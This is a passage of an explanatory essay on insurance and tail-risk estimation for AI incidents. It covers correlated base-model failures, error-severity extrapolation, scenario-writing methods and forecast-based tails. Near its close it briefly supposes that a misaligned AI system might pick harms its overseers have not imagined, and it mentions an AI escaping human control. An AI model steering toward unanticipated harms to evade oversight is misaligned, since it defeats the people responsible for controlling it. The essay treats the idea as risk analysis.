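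Three companies provide the base models for more than 80% of AI deployments, according to the same report, so one defect could lead to claims from a large part of an insurer's portfolio. The report advises insurers to exclude such losses for now, which protects the insurer but leaves its customers uninsured against a shared defect.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and coded whether each product covers the threat, excludes it or leaves the matter unclear. Some insurers advertise cover for chatbot errors or for models whose accuracy declines over time. Failures of a shared base model stand out as the one new kind of problem, because they break the usual requirement that losses be largely independent. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon called this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated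 risk".

The survey contains no loss data and fits no severity distribution. A threat counted as covered if an insurer's public description named it, and Leung and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on the cover that contracts provide. An advertised product shows that an insurer will accept a risk at some price, usually with a limit on the payout. Because that limit protects the insurer from extreme losses, the existence of insurance is not evidence that the tail is light.

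### Can small failures predict large ones?

Evaluation scores can replace claims data only if the failures that appear in tests predict the ones that cause serious losses. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) tested a version of this idea on 21 open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download). It borrowed the Gutenberg–Richter law for earthquakes,

log₁₀ N(M) = a − b · M,

where N(M) is the number of errors with a severity score of at least M. The slope b came from errors on the easier questions, and the fitted line then predicted the number of severe errors on the hardest ones.

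The predictions ranked the models moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.44, but only four of the 21 predicted counts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and the other 17 were too low. The average slope was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, at 0.92 and 0.96, but harder questions made errors more frequent at every level of severity.

This suggests a tail exponent may carry over from tests to real use even when the incident rate does not. An insurer would then need to know how difficult a customer's tasks are as well as how many there are. However, the severity scores measure the answers, not the harm that follows from them.

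*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines the similar method of Jones and colleagues, who fitted a straight line to the highest scores in a small test and extended it. This extrapolation is reliable only if the log survival function stays nearly straight out to the scale of real use, which is true of an exponential tail but not of a Gaussian, lognormal or Pareto one.

The method also misses kinds of task that are absent from the test. Suppose one task in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind. A test with 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 real tasks should contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line describes only the other tasks, and nobody can tell from its fit to the test data that the dangerous kind is missing.

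### *Dark Speculation* and harms without precedent

Incident records have the same gap on a larger scale. If a kind of catastrophe has a 1% chance of occurring each year, a ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no example. A tail fitted to that record covers larger harms of the kinds that have already happened, but not a different kind of harm with its own frequency and typical size.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling the gap with invented scenarios. The US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, although no such attack has occurred.

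Their model starts with a compound Poisson process, which is a Poisson process in which each event causes a random loss. They then add gradual change, which gives a Lévy process (one whose changes over separate periods are independent and, for periods of equal length, follow the same law):

X(t) = c·t + s·w(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)).

Here c·t is a steady trend, s·w(t) is continuous random variation, N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and the Zs are their losses. Sums of independent Lévy processes are also Lévy processes, which lets Carpenter and colleagues write total risk as the sum of three classes of event:

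- events that have already occurred;
- events that someone has imagined but that have not occurred;
- events that nobody has imagined, which they label *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows").

In each round, one group writes a detailed scenario and a separate group of underwriters estimates its frequency and its loss. The event thereby moves from the third class to the second. An analyst who doesn't take part might still think of some of these events. If that analyst takes account of a fraction π of them, the resulting estimate differs from the full one by

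−(1 − π) × frequency × mean loss.

Suppose observed kinds of incident cost $10 million a year on average, and an imagined catastrophe would cost $5 billion once a century, or $50 million a year. An analyst with π = 0.2 would count only a fifth of that $50 million, and so estimate a total of $20 million a year instead of $60 million. More data on the observed incidents would make the $10 million more precise but would not reduce the $40 million difference.

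The formula measures how far apart two analysts' estimates are, but not how close either is to the truth. If underwriters give an impossible scenario a frequency of once a century, the analyst who ignores it will be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that imagined losses are not checked against reality, but their model assumes that the errors average out to zero. They also consider the possibility that frightened underwriters exaggerate a risk. Their main safeguard is to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters, so that a vivid story doesn't automatically receive a high probability.

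Heavy tails are also a problem, because the proofs use moment-generating functions, the averages of e^(sZ), which in the usual sense must be finite for some positive s. This rules out every heavy-tailed loss, including the lognormal. But the result for the mean still holds whenever the mean is finite. The results for the variance fail if α is 2 or less, as it seems to be for most cyber and accident losses. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that real attacks may trigger each other or have a common cause, while their model assumes independent events.

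Scenarios are especially relevant to deliberate misuse, because an analyst can break an attack into stages and estimate each one. In one scenario, *Dark Speculation* follows a terrorist from asking an AI system for help with a chemical weapon to releasing the weapon on a subway, and then considers where the authorities could have intervened. Separate estimates make the assumptions easier to challenge, but their errors multiply. If an estimate is the product of four probabilities, each uncertain by a factor of three, it is uncertain by a factor of about nine if the errors are independent and 81 if they are all in the same direction.

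The third class remains unmeasured no matter how many scenarios people write. Writing them may even affect this class, because a misaligned AI system might choose harms that its overseers have not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason.

### Tails drawn through forecasts

Another way to deal with missing catastrophes is to fit a distribution to people's forecasts of them. A power law fitted to predictions of small AI catastrophes on the forecasting site Metaculus gives a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction will cause human extinction before 2100.

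Such calculations depend heavily on the exponent. They need the exponent of the survival function, but published figures are often exponents of the density, which are higher by one. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports density exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 in three sets of data on wars, so the survival exponent is only about 0.6. Suppose someone gives AI a 6% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years. Under a power law with survival exponent α, the chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity is then 6% × 10^α. With an exponent of 0.6, this is 24%, which is high but not contradictory. Mistakenly using 1.6, a typical published figure for wars, gives 239%, which is impossible and would seem to refute the forecast.

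The forecaster could also reject the power law. Someone who expects a superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or nobody would put the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity only slightly above 6%. Wars are a poor test of that belief, since the reasons they vary in size may not apply to a single AI system that has escaped human control. Past incidents can't settle the disagreement, because none has come close to killing a tenth of humanity.

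The more basic objection is that forecasts are opinions about the same unknown future, often formed from the same arguments, while recorded losses are separate results of whatever process causes them. Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of average opinion, but it doesn't remove a mistake they share. The standard error of a curve fitted to forecasts therefore does not measure how far the curve is from the truth.

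The opinions also vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 2.13% among superforecasters (forecasters with excellent records) and 12% among AI specialists. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of the tournament's 163 forecasts of AI extinction were exactly zero. The geometric mean, a common way to combine probabilities, is zero if any forecast is zero, so the combined estimate can depend on how the analyst handles a few extreme answers.

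Forecasts can still inform the frequency of an imagined event in a model like that of Carpenter and colleagues. But modellers should keep them out of the data used to fit the tail and put them in a separate part of the estimate, where a reader can remove them.

### A rule for reporting estimates

Anyone who publishes an estimate of AI incident severity should state the unit of harm, the threshold above which the tail was fitted, the exposure, the rival distributions and how much their results differ. Clauset and Woodard's *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* is a good example. With a power law fitted to attacks that killed at least ten people, they estimated a 30% chance of an attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 in the period they studied, with an interval from 20% to 41%. When they estimated the threshold from the data, the estimate rose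 only to 35%, but the interval widened to 18% to 67%. Their lognormal and stretched exponential fits roughly followed the power law over the range of the data.

Applied to the earlier example, with a mean loss of $1 million, the rule might produce the following report:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Direct financial loss in dollars; one fault in one system counts as one incident |
| Threshold | Tail fitted to the largest 50 of 1,000 losses; reporting probably complete in that range |
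| Exposure | 20 million tasks a year, with one incident per two million tasks |
| Rival distributions | Lognormal and Pareto; Gaussian rejected |
| Spread at one incident in 1,000 | $33 million to $34 million |
| Spread at one incident in a million | $429 million to $3.3 billion; about $680 million to $57 billion for the Pareto with its sampling error |
| Imagined events | Listed separately, with the source of each frequency and loss |

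The spread is most useful when it includes a limit that matters to someone. Suppose the company has $1 billion in capital. At ten incidents a year, the annual probability of a single loss large enough to bankrupt it is about one in two million under the lognormal and one in 16,000 under the Pareto. The company might accept either. At 10,000 incidents a year, the probabilities are about 0.05% and 6%, and the company would have to decide whether to expand, without knowing which figure is more accurate.
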